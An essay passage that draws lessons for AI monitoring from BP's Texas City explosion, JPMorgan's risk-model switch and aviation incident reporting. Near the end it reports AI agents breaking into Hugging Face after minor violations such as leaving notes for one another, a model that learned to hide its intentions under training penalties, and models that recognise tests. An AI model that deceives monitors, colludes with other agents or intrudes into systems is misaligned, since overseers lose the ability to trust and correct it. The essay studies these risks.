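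In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The same day, it disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, and the loss eventually grew to more than $6 billion. By April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth model for these trades since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

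### How good figures go with bad conditions

A company that wants a monthly safety figure will end up counting injuries, because they happen every month and explosions don't. In 2004 the Texas City refinery also recorded 48,000 observations of how safely people were working. Such a large number can look thorough, but the programme did not usually examine equipment or management.

Even relevant counts can mislead if people count different things. The Baker panel found that at the end of 2005 BP's Toledo refinery reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections and its Carson refinery about 360. Toledo counted individual points on its pipes, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many overdue points. Carson may therefore have been further behind, even though its figure was about a fifth of Toledo's. Coverage figures for AI monitoring can mislead in the same way.

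In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Central banks had noticed that some measures of money moved in step with the economy, and had tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

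At Texas City, the injury rate was the only safety measure in the bonus scheme for 2003 and 2004. Safety determined 10% of the bonus, while costs determined 50%. A site can lower its injury rate by preventing injuries or by not reporting them. If five of 20 injuries go unreported, the rate falls by 25% even though nobody is safer. In its plan for 2005, the refinery itself listed as a major risk that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. However, the Chemical Safety Board did not show that the injury rate was false, and managers may have been wrong about explosions but right about injuries.

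Targets can also do some good. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its planned process safety actions on time. BP took this measure out of the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the share had fallen to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The bonus did seem to get more actions completed on time, although a completed action may only mean that somebody marked it as complete.

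People also get used to warning signs. In her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to accept some damage, and later somewhat more. They followed the proper review process and did not think the risk was reckless.

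The tower at Texas City had a similar history. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and the operators didn't report it. If each of 15 such startups had a one in 50 chance of causing a disaster (both figures are invented), all 15 would pass without one

0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74%

of the time. A long run of lucky escapes is what people should expect to see even when the practice is very dangerous. At JPMorgan, managers often ended a breach of a risk limit by raising the limit.

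Reports can also lose bad news as they move up an organisation. Each BP refinery wrote an annual safety report. Staff at the next level merged it with the others, and managers above them condensed the result for the group's chief executive. The report for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. Merging figures can obscure bad results even if nobody hides anything. If five refineries start with the same number of incidents, and four cut theirs by 10% while the fifth has 30% more, the total falls by 2%. At BP, the figures that reached the head of the refining and marketing business no longer showed individual refineries.

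Audits may miss these failures if auditors check only the paperwork. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, because the systems produce documents that an outsider can inspect. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people. The Baker panel found that BP's process safety audits focused on whether legally required management systems existed, and did not appear to test whether they worked.

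Paperwork at Texas City could satisfy an auditor even though it recorded work that had not been done. Staff ticked off steps of the startup procedure that they had not carried out. They also approved the position of trailers without properly analysing the danger, and all 15 victims died in or around those trailers. JPMorgan stated in its quarterly report of May 10, 2012 that its managers had found the bank's disclosure controls effective, according to an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. The bank had to correct its VaR in the same report.

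Power's criticism doesn't fit every check. An internal audit in 2003 found that the Texas City refinery was in poor condition. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 people there reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. These checks found the danger, but BP's managers did too little about it.

### What made aviation's figures trustworthy

Passengers have good reason to trust airlines' safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Much of this nearly fortyfold improvement came from better engines, navigation and collision warnings, but the industry also became very good at finding out what to fix.

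On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names from the reports before anyone else sees them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, though this does not cover crimes or accidents.

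The staff at Texas City who feared blame had no such protection. NASA also warns against using the number of reports to judge how common a problem is, because some people report and others don't. The system's value lies in what the reports describe. An airline therefore has little to gain from a low count, so the system avoids the distortion that Goodhart described.

Nobody can improve aviation's accident rate by changing what counts as a crash. Flight recorders run without the crew's help, usually survive a crash, and give investigators evidence to compare with the wreckage, radar data and witness accounts. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, neither regulates nor promotes airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. It publishes its findings, and the law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits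 for damages.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show what happens when some of this is missing. Before the aircraft entered service, the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, which relied on its own assumptions about how quickly pilots would react if new flight control software malfunctioned. After the first crash, in October 2018, flight recorder data soon pointed to that software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed in March 2019. The recorder data and the FAA's analysis had revealed the danger, but the independent check before certification had failed, and the FAA wrongly chose to wait for the fix.

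### How far the comparison applies to AI

Like the control room accidents, these cases can't show how common misplaced trust is. Suppose, hypothetically, that 180 of 200 refineries judge their process safety by injury rates, and two of the 180 explode. Both investigations would find misplaced trust, although the other 178 refineries that shared it had no explosion. The 20 refineries that didn't rely on injury rates would be too few to show whether they were any safer. The cases are useful for the mechanisms they reveal, some of which could operate at an AI developer.

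Developers choose most of their own measures, and good results bring them customers and investors. OpenAI's coverage figure of 99.9%, for example, left out the research workloads behind the attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the company chose the figure to mislead. But BP's managers also believed their own figures, so sincerity does little to protect a company from false reassurance.

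A developer that replaces a monitor or a test suite can guard against JPMorgan's mistake with little effort by running the old and new versions on the same transcripts for a while and publishing both results. If the new monitor raises half as many flags on identical transcripts, the change came from the monitor and not from the model. Each new model, like the Nimrod after its modifications, differs from the version before it, so months of good conduct by its predecessor are only partial evidence about it.

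In some ways AI developers are much better placed than BP was. The refinery's computers held records of its earlier startups, but managers didn't review them. An AI monitor can read every transcript. Agents also misbehave often enough for developers to count the misconduct directly.

It is less certain whether minor misconduct predicts serious misconduct. At Texas City, cuts and falls had little to do with explosions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had begun with small violations, such as leaving notes for one another, which suggests that minor and serious misconduct are more closely connected in AI agents. But this is only one incident, and investigators looked for early signs after they already knew the outcome.

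The greatest difference between AI and the BP case is that Goodhart's law can affect the model as well as the company that measures it, which makes the problem harder. Workers could hide an injury from BP, but the tower could not learn where the inspectors looked. A language model may recognise a test, and training can change it in response to the measure, as when OpenAI's penalties taught a model to hide its intentions.

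Developers can keep some tests and monitors out of training, but they may still use them to choose which version to release. In an invented example, a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each of which truly fails 5% of the time, and gives each one 400 test cases. Chance alone will spread the measured rates, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

The best of 20 such results will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than average, so the chosen version will show a failure rate of about 3%. The published figure is two-fifths too low, even though no version was trained on the test and nobody cheated. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of cases would correct it.

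AI developers already have something like the flight recorder, which helped make aviation's figures trustworthy, but the company under investigation controls it. They have no established equivalent of NASA's reporting system, through which employees at one company could warn those at another. Some of the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems took place as early as April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic's staff noticed in the spring, OpenAI was in the same position as TWA, running similar tests without a warning that Anthropic could have given.
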